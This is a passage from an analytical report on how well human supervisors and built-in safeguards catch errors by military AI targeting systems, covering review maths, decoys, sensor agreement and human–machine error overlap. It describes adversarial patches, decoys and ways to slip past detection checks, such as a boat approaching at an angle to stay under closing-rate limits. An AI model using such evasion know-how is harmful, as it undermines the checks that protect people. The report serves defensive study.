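Nobody can investigate every output in depth, so supervisors have to choose which ones to check further. This requires recognising unusual cases, which is the skill that human review is supposed to add. Hawley agrees with Scharre that Patriot's algorithms are brittle and that ambiguous cases are left to the operators. But operators can handle these cases only if they have the time and expertise, and Hawley has seen many crews that had neither.

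One obstacle is boredom. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant for that long. Operators who watch a system instead of controlling it are slower to notice that something is wrong, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can respond usefully. They also get less practice, so their skills fade, even though an automated system usually demands a deeper understanding than a manual one.

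Training can make this worse. Before 2003, Patriot crews spent much of their training on fixed drills, and Hawley thinks this left them brittle in the same sense as the software. That view directly challenges the idea that human judgement is flexible by nature. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. In operational tests, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when they faced something they had not trained for.

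Hawley writes that an undertrained crew turns Patriot into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules on human control. His evidence comes mainly from long experience with one weapon, and it can't separate what people are unable to do from what the Army failed to teach them. Hawley seems to blame both. *Patriot Wars* calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects, but it also points to aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control centres, where people stay wary for years. It recommends training on hard cases and longer service in the same job.

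Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, also has doubts about supervision. Cummings has argued that operators under time pressure are prone to automation bias, and would rather certify a weapon before it is used than rely on a person to catch its mistakes in combat. But Cummings has also written that human expertise matters most where uncertainty is high and no rule fits, which is close to Scharre's view. The two disagree largely over whether a person at a screen can apply that expertise in time.

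Heuer thinks that warning supervisors about decoys and telling them to be suspicious can backfire. A suspicious person trusts all the evidence less and falls back on what they already believed, so they tend to reject evidence that doesn't fit. Suppose a real launcher is parked in a schoolyard and a dummy is at the edge of a wood. A supervisor who has just heard a lecture on decoys may reject the real launcher because it is in an odd place and approve the dummy because it is where they expect a launcher to be.

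Whaley thought an alert opponent could avoid being deceived, but that alertness had to come with a method. Analysts who identified a dummy usually deleted it from their maps. Whaley wanted them to map the dummies too, because the pattern might reveal what the enemy wanted them to believe. Heuer's method is to write down several explanations, including deception, and work out what an observer would see if each were true. For example, a real battery should have supply trucks, and an analyst who has written this down is more likely to notice when there aren't any. Without such a list, people are bad at noticing what is missing. In an experiment with diagrams meant to show everything that could go wrong in a system, even experts failed to notice that the researchers had left parts out.

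These methods suit an intelligence office with days to spare much better than a supervisor with ten seconds to approve a strike. The office could, however, use them beforehand to give supervisors a short list of things to look for. Chinese military writers, who worry that their own commanders will become dependent on technology, instead want war games in which officers have to spot bad advice from an AI and overrule it. The hard question is whether such practice would help officers recognise a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

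### Why rare errors slip through

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor has a reason to let most errors through if errors are rare. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, helps explain why. It separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before acting.

An output is sound if the supervisor should approve it and unsound if they should reject it. Each output gives the supervisor some impression that something is wrong, and x is the strength of that impression. The values of x follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for sound outputs and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for unsound ones. The supervisor's sensitivity is d′. When d′ is 0, the two curves are identical and the supervisor can't tell the two kinds of output apart. The curves overlap less as d′ rises.

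The supervisor rejects any output for which x is above a cut-off, c, known as the criterion. Rejecting an unsound output is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the rate of wrongful overrides:

catch rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

wrongful override rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Lowering c raises both rates, so a supervisor with a given sensitivity can't choose them separately.

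A supervisor with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, halfway between the two means at c = 1, catches 84% of unsound outputs and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones. If 1 output in 100 is unsound, then 10,000 outputs include 100 unsound ones, of which the supervisor catches 84. The supervisor also rejects about 1,571 of the 9,900 sound outputs. Review therefore raises the total number of errors from 100 to almost 1,600.

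To do better, the supervisor should reject an output only when the expected cost of approving it is higher than the expected cost of rejecting it. An impression of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from an unsound output as from a sound one. Setting this ratio equal to R and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

R = (sound outputs / unsound outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

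If all errors count equally, R is 99 and the best criterion is 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3. With that criterion, the supervisor rejects hardly any sound outputs but catches only about 10% of the unsound ones. Total errors fall from 100 to 95.

When 99 outputs in 100 are sound, even an impression that is 20 times as likely to come from an unsound output as from a sound one leaves only a 17% chance that the output is unsound, so approving it is more likely to be correct. A supervisor judged on overall accuracy should therefore approve nearly everything. An officer who keeps clicking "accept" may be following the best policy for that goal, without being lazy or biased.

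The result depends heavily on how rare unsound outputs are. With the same sensitivity, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, a supervisor using the best criterion catches about 46% of unsound outputs when they make up 1 in 10, but less than 1% when they make up 1 in 1,000. Deception isn't always rare in war. Maurin cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. The rarity argument is much weaker for such swarms than for a campaign where an enemy uses a few good decoys among thousands of real vehicles.

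Sensitivity (d′) matters just as much, and good decoys and misleading displays both reduce it. If d′ falls from 2 to 1 while 1 output in 100 is unsound, a supervisor using the criterion that minimises total errors will catch almost none of the unsound outputs. A supervisor without outside information has a d′ of 0 against a perfect decoy, and moving the criterion can't help.

### The price of catching more

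Defenders of human review fairly reply that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. If it does 50 times as much harm, R is 99/50, or 1.98, and the best criterion drops to about 1.34. The supervisor then catches about 74% of unsound outputs and rejects about 9% of sound ones.

| Policy for 10,000 outputs | Unsound outputs caught, of 100 | Sound outputs rejected, of 9,900 | Total errors | Total cost if a miss counts as 50 |
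|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Fewest errors (c = 3.30) | 10 | 5 | 95 | 4,519 |
| Lowest cost (c = 1.34) | 74 | 890 | 915 | 2,165 |
| Neutral (c = 1) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 | 2,364 |

The same supervisor catches 10% or 74% depending on what the commander asks for, so the low catch rate is not a fixed human limit. The policy with the 74% catch rate produces more than nine times as many errors as no review, but less than half the harm.

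The rule would feel strange to follow, though, because supervisors would have to reject any target with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong, including many they believe are sound. Only about one rejection in 13 would be correct. At 5,000 targets a day, the rate Manson gave for Maven, supervisors would stop about 37 unsound attacks a day and block about 445 sound ones.

Commanders would probably accept this for some targets. Wrongly rejecting a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow delays the strike by a day and perhaps requires another drone flight. Wrongly rejecting a missile launcher that is about to fire could let it kill people. In air defence, rejecting 9% of genuine incoming missiles could be a disaster. Hawley warns about operators who trust the automation too little during a mass missile attack, and supports a high level of automation then.

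The Patriot units offer one real example of what commanders will accept. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask, so this practically took Patriot out of the war. That is a far greater loss than rejecting 9% of sound outputs. The commanders accepted it right after the system had destroyed two friendly aircraft, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

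Caution is harder to sustain when nothing has gone wrong lately. If a supervisor wrongly rejects a real launcher as a target, the mistake may soon become obvious because the launcher fires the next day. When the supervisor correctly rejects a rubber decoy, often nobody learns that it was a decoy, because nobody attacks it. Commanders would then mostly hear about the supervisor's mistakes and might press for fewer rejections. An enemy could add to the pressure by provoking false alarms until the other side stops taking alarms seriously, a tactic Heuer describes.

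Commanders can reduce wrongful rejections by treating a rejection as a request for a second look. Suppose a second reviewer is as sensitive as the first, has independent evidence, gives each kind of error the same weight, and sets the best criterion for the cases the first reviewer sends on. Together they still catch about 71% of unsound outputs, while wrongful rejections fall from 9% to about 3.5%. At 5,000 targets a day, the second reviewer would receive about 480 cases, which is 40 hours of work at five minutes each. Five people could do that in a day, but there would be no time for a second review when a missile is already in the air.

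## The case for safeguards built into the machine

Some engineers would rather focus on making the weapon itself harder to fool. Cummings argues for this in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), starting with two disasters in which people chose the target. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

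Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want every attack to stay under "meaningful human control". Cummings objects that this could describe someone who releases a missile from 4,000 miles away, and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the military would also have to prove in tests that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances.

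In Cummings's view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets that standard for buildings and bridges, because it uses stored maps of the scene and no machine learning. In 2019 Cummings thought machine vision fell far short for moving targets and ones that appear unexpectedly, and that people should keep identifying them. A network that recognised a school bus could fail when the bus lay on its side, and vehicles often end up in odd positions in a war. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the collapse in accuracy that Shaya measured on new scenes in 2026 suggests the problem remains.

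Certification also needs a lot of trials. If a classifier rejects all n decoys in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below p only if

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 decoys without a mistake. The result applies only to decoys like those tested, and the enemy chooses which decoys to build. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that a certificate based on normal conditions stops being valid once an adversary is active. It recommends continuous testing, with software that searches simulations for situations where the system fails. Showing that the weapon does better than people would also require testing people on the same decoys.

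### Requiring sensors to agree

A rubber tank may fool a camera but not a thermal sensor, which detects heat. A weapon could carry both and attack only if both indicate a target. As with a person and a classifier, the benefit depends on how often the same decoys fool both sensors. Suppose decoys fool the camera 50% of the time and the thermal sensor 30% of the time. If the sensors fail independently, decoys fool both 15% of the time. If every decoy that fools the thermal sensor also fools the camera, decoys fool both 30% of the time, and the camera adds no protection.

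| Rule for accepting a target | Decoys accepted, independent failures | Decoys accepted, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Optical sensor alone | 50% | 50% |
| Thermal sensor alone | 30% | 30% |
| Both must agree | 15% | 30% |
| Either one is enough | 65% | 50% |

Camouflage reverses the effect of the rules. Suppose a net hides a real vehicle from the optical sensor half the time and, independently, from the thermal sensor 30% of the time. A system that requires both sensors to agree misses the vehicle 65% of the time, while one that accepts a detection from either one misses it 15% of the time. Commanders could use the looser rule for searching and the stricter one for firing.

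It is optimistic to assume that the sensors fail independently, because the same people build the whole decoy. For example, half of an enemy's decoys might be good ones that fool the optical sensor 80% of the time and the thermal sensor 60% of the time, while the other half are cheap ones that fool the optical sensor 20% of the time and the thermal sensor never. On average, the decoys would fool the optical sensor 50% of the time and the thermal sensor 30% of the time. If failures were independent across all decoys, both sensors would be fooled 15% of the time. But even if the sensors fail independently within each type of decoy, both are fooled 24% of the time.

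Sensor agreement should work well against adversarial patches because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a pattern that confuses a camera would not fool a radar. But they also describe a case in which several sensors failed together without any deception. In 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software changed the pedestrian's label at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems track each object continuously, whatever its current label.

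### Checking movement against the label

An object's movement can reveal what it is even when its appearance is deceptive. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested this idea on uncrewed surface vessels, the explosive boats that Ukraine has used against Russian warships and the Houthis against merchant shipping. Some Houthi attacks used fishing boats, and some boats carried dummies that could pass for a crew.

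Reifschneider first tested adversarial patches for the hull, adding them digitally to photographs and using only patterns that a printer could reproduce. When the attacker knew the model completely, two detectors missed 18% and 23% of the boats that they had found without a patch. The miss rate fell to between 5% and 8% against a detector with a different design from the one the attacker had used. None of the 420 attempts turned a hostile label into a benign one, but they reused the same few dozen photographs, so this result is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. An earlier study that Reifschneider cites reported that a similar method made a detector label cars as buses in over 90% of trials.

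A boat that the camera misses still appears on radar, so an alarm for radar tracks with no matching camera detection would catch it. Physical disguise avoids that alarm because the camera does detect the boat but labels it as, say, a pleasure craft. Reifschneider therefore compares the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar, which the attacker cannot easily falsify. The system flags a supposed pleasure craft if it travels faster than 21.9 knots or approaches the protected site faster than 10.9 knots. Reifschneider set these limits so that about 5% of ordinary pleasure craft would exceed each one. The approach speed depends on direction:

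closing rate = speed × cos(angle between the boat's course and the direct line to the site)

When boats headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, the speed check caught about 12% of them and the closing-rate check caught 94–95%. An attacker who knows about the checks can approach at an angle. A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line, closes at only about 10 knots and usually escapes both checks. A boat travelling at 30 knots, 70 degrees off, closes just as slowly, but the speed check catches it 99% of the time. A boat that stays below both limits needs at least 31 minutes to reach the site from six nautical miles out, which gives a patrol more time to notice it. If the 20-knot boat turns directly towards the site for the last mile, the system usually flags it, but with only about half a minute's warning.

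Reifschneider simulated the attack runs and attached them to recorded tracks of real boats, so the percentages are better for comparing checks than for predicting performance in a port. The label also contributed less than the idea suggests, since detection of these direct approaches fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points when every type of boat shared one closing-rate limit. Most of the benefit came from knowing which site the attacker wanted to reach. An army searching a forest for missile launchers has no such site to work from, and a parked decoy has no motion to check.

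### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more general safeguard measures how far an input lies from the training data, whatever the reason. One common method records the average μ of a set of features, along with a matrix Σ that describes how they vary together. It then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input x:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The system flags an input if its D² is above a limit that only, say, 5% of ordinary inputs exceed. This could catch tricks nobody has listed in advance, such as a truck with zebra stripes or a Marine in a cardboard box.

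The drawback is that ordinary variation in the other features can hide a suspicious one. Suppose ten independent features follow bell curves, and an attack is unusual in just one, at three standard deviations from the average. A check on that feature alone, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would always flag the attack. The Mahalanobis check, at the same false-alarm rate, would flag it only about 41% of the time. A similar effect may explain Reifschneider's results, in which the Mahalanobis method caught at most 12% of the direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots. The best general method caught about 80%, still well below the simple closing-rate check.

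Anomaly detection is particularly weak against good decoys, because their builders try to make them look exactly like the training images. It is better suited to unfamiliar conditions, but may flag too much. A detector trained on desert footage might flag almost everything in the Philippines. Those warnings would be correct, but the commander would have no usable classifier.

### Holding fire

A weapon can be designed to hold fire when its classifier's confidence is low or another check finds a problem. The confidence threshold, like a supervisor's criterion, depends on how the harm of a wrong attack compares with the harm of holding fire. If a wrong attack is 50 times as bad as holding fire, the weapon should attack only when the label is about 98% likely to be right. The threshold should be higher when holding fire does less harm.

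Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has given a reason to set a higher threshold for firing for machines than for soldiers. A soldier who hesitates may die, whereas a robot can wait, move closer or be sacrificed. This argument is most convincing for a cheap scouting robot and much weaker for an air-defence battery, where holding fire puts other people at risk. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that breaks a set of legal and ethical rules. He does not expect robots with such software to be perfect, but thinks they could behave better than frightened or angry soldiers.

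Restraint also depends on a good estimate of the probability that the label is right, and confidence scores often don't provide one. A robot that waits and looks again might still attack a convincing decoy, unless the second look comes from a new angle or a different sensor.

### Retraining against camouflage

Retraining can make a classifier more accurate, whereas a threshold only makes it act less often. Stein and colleagues took photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and used AI image editors to add artificial branches, nets and multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor. Retraining on the better editor's images raised the detector's score from 54.1 to 74.2 on real vehicles under foliage and from 60.4 to 74.8 on vehicles under netting. Its score on uncamouflaged vehicles barely changed.

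Some of this improvement was possible without realistic camouflage. Covering parts of the training images with black bars raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6, more than two-fifths of the gain from the better editor. The detector probably learned to detect partly hidden vehicles.

The same editor seemed to make the detector worse against multi-spectral camouflage. The detector's score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although scores varied enough between training runs that this may be chance. The editor drew this camouflage badly, probably because it had seen few examples. Stein and colleagues then trained the editor on 14 pairs of images based on real multi-spectral camouflage. When half of the detector's training images were artificial, its score on that type reached 79.8, but its overall score on camouflaged vehicles dropped from 69.9 to 64.9. An army that meets a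 new kind of camouflage in war may likewise need pictures of it before it can retrain its detector, and may lose some accuracy on other camouflage.

Zhang and colleagues found that retraining also worked against a simple radar trick. Simulated metal reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56.

### How practical the attacks are

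The value of these safeguards depends on how easily an enemy can carry out the attacks. In a RAND Corporation study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the American military than academic research implies. They estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances, so it could protect only something that rarely moves. Ordinary ways of hiding objects are often cheaper and more effective.

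They also calculated that if a patch fooled the detector on 99% of video frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors on different frames are unrelated, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Keeping the model secret gave only limited protection. In a test with small everyday images, attacks lowered a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The study's reassuring conclusion does not apply to decoys.

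DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019, when, according to DARPA, most defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined beforehand. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual test platform, a software toolbox and a dataset for studying physical patches among the programme's public products. As the programme was winding down, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quoted a DARPA official who called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art" and said that DARPA had passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office, but gave no figures for how well they worked.

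The newer programme, SABER, plans to test attacks on ground vehicles and drones outside the laboratory. When it began, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and DARPA's *SABER* describes the risks as "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that laboratory researchers usually control the data and know how the AI works, so their results may not carry over to war. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research has focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

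SABER uses a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, measured on a standard scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. A cheap attack that takes an hour can therefore score higher than a more damaging one that takes months, which fits RAND's emphasis on practicality. The red team also has to consider attacks on several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

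The plan called for two nine-month exercises, one with ground vehicles and one with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract, but no test results appear to be public. The evidence that Cummings's certification would need about adversarial attacks is therefore still missing.

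### What happens to the cases a machine refuses

Critics can object that built-in checks stop only the tricks engineers anticipated, and that enemies adapt, perhaps by putting a heater in a decoy or steering a boat at an angle. Defenders can answer that adapting makes decoys more expensive and attacks slower. Retraining the software can also force the enemy to find new attacks, since an adversarial attack may work only until the other side discovers it. But Zhang and colleagues note that attacks designed to hide something are hard to discover, and they recommend that people watch the software for patterns of failure, so this safeguard still depends partly on human attention.

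A weapon whose safeguards stop it from acting also has to pass the case to someone or let the target go. Letting it go may be acceptable for a drone that has lost its link to the operator, but not for a battery facing an incoming missile. Reifschneider intends the motion checks only to prioritize alerts. Used together, they wrongly flagged 4.9% of all ordinary boats and 12.3% of pleasure craft. If 300 pleasure craft approached a port each day, the checks would raise about 37 false alarms a day.

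Even so, imperfect checks could make supervisors more effective by sending them cases in which errors are more common. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsound, suppose that an automatic check flags 60 of the unsound outputs and 5% of the sound ones. The supervisor then reviews 555 cases instead of 10,000, and about 11% of them are unsound. With the same sensitivity as before (d′ = 2) and the criterion that minimises total errors, the supervisor catches about 29 unsound outputs, compared with 10 when reviewing everything. Total errors fall from 95 to about 81.

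This assumes that the flagged errors are no harder for a person to recognise than the rest. The other 40 unsound outputs would go through without human review and would probably include the best decoys.

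## Whether the same images fool people and classifiers

A supervisor can correct a classifier's mistake only on an image that the supervisor gets right. How often that happens depends on whether people and classifiers fail on the same images, which cannot be inferred from their accuracy alone. A person and a classifier that are each right 80% of the time might share all of their errors or none.

### Measuring shared errors

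Error consistency is a score for how far two observers fail on the same images. They agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and some of this agreement is luck. If a person is right with probability p, a model is right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, then

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

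A score of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images. A negative score means they tend to fail on different images.

Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and a model 80%. Chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. If they agree on 82% of images, the score is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Out of 100 images, both are wrong on 6, compared with 2 if their errors were unrelated. The person is right on 14 of the 20 images the model gets wrong, so the person can catch at most 70% of the model's errors, down from 90%.

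| Error consistency | Both wrong, of 100 images | Model's 20 errors that the person gets right | Model's 80 correct labels that the person gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.31 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.62 (highest possible here) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the person's answer always replaces the model's, the final accuracy is the person's own, so 10 images in 100 end up wrong in every row. When their errors overlap less, the person corrects more of the model's errors but also rejects more of its correct labels. Low overlap helps when both must approve an attack. If all 100 images show decoys, and an error means mistaking a decoy for a real launcher, 2 decoys are attacked when the errors are unrelated and 6 when the score is 0.31. Low overlap also helps if someone can settle disagreements, for example by sending a drone for a closer look.

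The score does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a classifier labels a bus a tank and a person thinks it is a tent, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Yet the person would still reject the label "tank", and nobody would attack the bus. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, looks only at images that both got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong label, again correcting for chance.

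### Blurred, noisy and faded pictures

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to compare people with 31 models. The images were photographs of everyday things in 16 categories, with distortions such as blur, noise and loss of contrast. There were 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, and four people had judged each in earlier laboratory tests.

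A given amount of blur is hard to compare with a given loss of contrast, so Xu and colleagues graded every distortion by its effect on people:

difficulty score = (mean result on distorted images − mean result on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

Each score is a participant's accuracy a, converted to ln(a / (1 − a)). Lower scores mean harder images. The distortions fell into four groups: about as easy as the originals, moderately hard, very hard, and so severe that people were only guessing. The comparison of models excluded the last group because shared errors mean little when nobody can recognize the object.

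Models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest images but often less accurate on very blurred ones. Human accuracy also varied less across kinds of distortion, whereas a model might handle one kind well and fail badly on another. This fits Scharre's description of machines as brittle, but it also suggests that a supervisor who second-guesses a model's labels on clear images will often be less accurate than the model.

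People shared more errors with one another than with almost any model. So a person should catch more errors when checking a classifier than when checking an equally accurate person. This supports using human supervisors, and the usual arguments about common sense leave it out.

How much a human supervisor adds depends on the kind of model. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns, made errors fairly similar to people's on moderately hard images. On images made very hard by blur or noise, their error consistency with people fell close to zero. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image more directly, were less like people than convolutional networks were on moderately hard images, but more like people on very hard ones. People also make many errors on very hard images, which limits how much a supervisor can help even when error consistency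 is near zero. Someone who gets half of these images right can catch only about half of the model's errors, even if their own errors are unrelated to the model's.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, made the most consistently human-like errors. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because people can predict and understand such failures more easily. But a supervisor who tends to make similar errors may have less to add. A supervisor who knows that a model struggles with blurred trucks can tell which pictures to examine, but this doesn't help much if the supervisor can't recognise the trucks either.

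The vision-language models in the study were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recognition errors in image descriptions have declined over time. Some remaining errors look easy for a person to catch, as when a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun.

Better models make any given level of error consistency more costly for the supervisor, since

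highest possible catch rate = p − error consistency × (1 − chance agreement) / (2(1 − q))

In the earlier example, this gives 70%. The figure falls to about 47% if the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the person's accuracy and the error consistency stay the same. The combined system then makes fewer shared errors than before, but the supervisor accounts for less of its reliability.

The results apply most directly to fog, poor cameras and long distances, because nobody designed these distortions to deceive. But on moderately hard images, a distortion often suggested the same wrong object to several people, and sometimes to the models as well, which Xu and colleagues call a "false lead". An enemy who could produce false leads on purpose might fool a whole team of supervisors along with the classifier. On very hard images, people's errors were more scattered, so a second person's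 opinion would be more independent.

### Camouflaged soldiers

In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, wanted to know whether a network's confidence score could replace slow and expensive tests of camouflage on people. That would work only if the same camouflage hides a soldier from both people and the network, in which case a human supervisor would be less likely to spot the soldiers the network misses.

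Researchers pasted a picture of a person into photographs of a sandy, bushy landscape and of Amsterdam, varying the person's position and suit. Each suit used colours from one of the two scenes, either as a single average colour or in a fractal pattern, with irregular blotches of many sizes like those in natural scenery. A network called YOLOv4-tiny then searched each picture for people.

Six participants, two of them authors of the study and none with a military background, looked at 64 of these pictures four times each. They pressed a key when they found the person and then pointed to the spot. Next they looked far away from the person and moved their gaze closer until they could recognise a human figure out of the corner of their eye. The further their gaze was from the person at that point, the more conspicuous the person was.

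The network detected people more confidently when the participants found them more conspicuous. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.76, where 1 means they put the pictures in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the network's confidence and search time was −0.65, so participants generally took longer to find the person in pictures where the network was less confident. Matching the suit's colours to the background made the person harder for both the participants and the network to find.

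The agreement was weaker in natural scenes. The same participants looked at 14 frames from a one-minute film of a soldier in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest. The network's confidence correlated with conspicuousness at 0.58, but its correlation with search time was −0.30 and not statistically significant. In every frame, participants found the soldier within about three-quarters of a second on average, so search times could not vary much. With only 14 frames, the true correlation with conspicuousness could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.85.

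These correlations show that people and the network find the same pictures difficult, but participants pointed to the wrong place in only four of roughly 1,500 attempts on the 64 pasted pictures. A human check would therefore have found nearly everyone the network missed. But the participants knew that each picture contained exactly one person, and they saw every picture several times. A supervisor scanning hours of video doesn't know how many people, if any, will appear and may stop looking too soon.

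One suit fooled the network much more than it fooled people. It had the fractal pattern in colours from the bushy landscape, with strong contrasts that broke up the outline of the body. In the city, participants found someone wearing bush colours in 860 milliseconds on average, faster than the 935 they took for city colours. Yet the network had low confidence when detecting a person in the fractal suit in either place, and in the city it did worse when the person was close than when they were far away.

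Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the blotches seemed to remove an arm or another body part at close range. The network apparently needed most of a body to be visible, whereas a person can recognise someone from part of one. The network also missed the soldier in the film when they squatted. This resembles the case of the somersaulting Marines, but this study also had human observers for comparison.

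The study was small and tested a fast, lightweight network that was already old in 2025. Newer detectors cope better with partly hidden or camouflaged people, so they may not have this weakness. The effect of colour seems more likely to last, because a suit that matches its background gives any observer less contrast to detect, however it was trained.

### Whether adversarial images affect people

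Danks argued that adversarial attacks typically don't affect people, but people who only glimpse an image are a partial exception. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) calculated changes to photographs that fooled ten networks at once. They first passed the images through a simulation of the eye that blurred everything away from the centre of view. This made the changes more likely to use details that people can see.

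The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise that cut short visual processing. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. In one condition, neither answer was right. The picture might show an aeroplane, with changes that pushed networks towards "dog". These changes drew people towards the same answer as the networks, whereas changes that only made the picture less clear should not have favoured either answer. In another condition, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, to check whether any similar-looking noise would have the same effect.

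The changes were visible, but Elsayed and colleagues kept them weak enough that someone with unlimited time would still recognise the original object. The experiment is therefore compatible with Danks's claim for a supervisor who can study a picture for several seconds. It is more worrying for a drone operator who only glimpses a vehicle between trees. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later found that subtler changes can also influence people. Influencing some of people's choices is still a much weaker effect than making them confidently mistake an elephant for a clock, as such changes can do to a network.

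*Humans can decipher adversarial images* describes eight experiments in which people reliably predicted the wrong label a fooled machine would give, for pictures ranging from television static to altered photographs of objects. This ability could help a supervisor, because someone who sees why a machine might label a striped awning a vehicle is better placed to reject the label.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later weakened that hope by reanalysing earlier results and adding five experiments. Agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from participants making educated guesses from features such as colour and choosing from a short list of answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Human supervisors are therefore unlikely to share the machine's error, but they may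 also be poor at predicting it, so they would have to spot it by looking at the picture.

### Camouflage aimed at both observers

Early adversarial patterns tended to be garish because their designers optimised them only to fool a machine. A computer adjusted the colours step by step to lower a detector's confidence, without any penalty for bright colours or sharp contrasts. *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) studied patches that hide military aircraft from detectors in aerial images. A garish patch on a grey bomber may well hide the aircraft from the software while making it obvious to any analyst who sees the image.

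Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* describes printed designs that might make a machine see a camouflaged tank as a tree, even though the designs would look nothing like a tree to a person. The claim comes from a company writing about its own market, not from a test. If such designs worked, they would be a good argument for human review, provided that the supervisor saw the whole picture and not just a list of detected vehicles.

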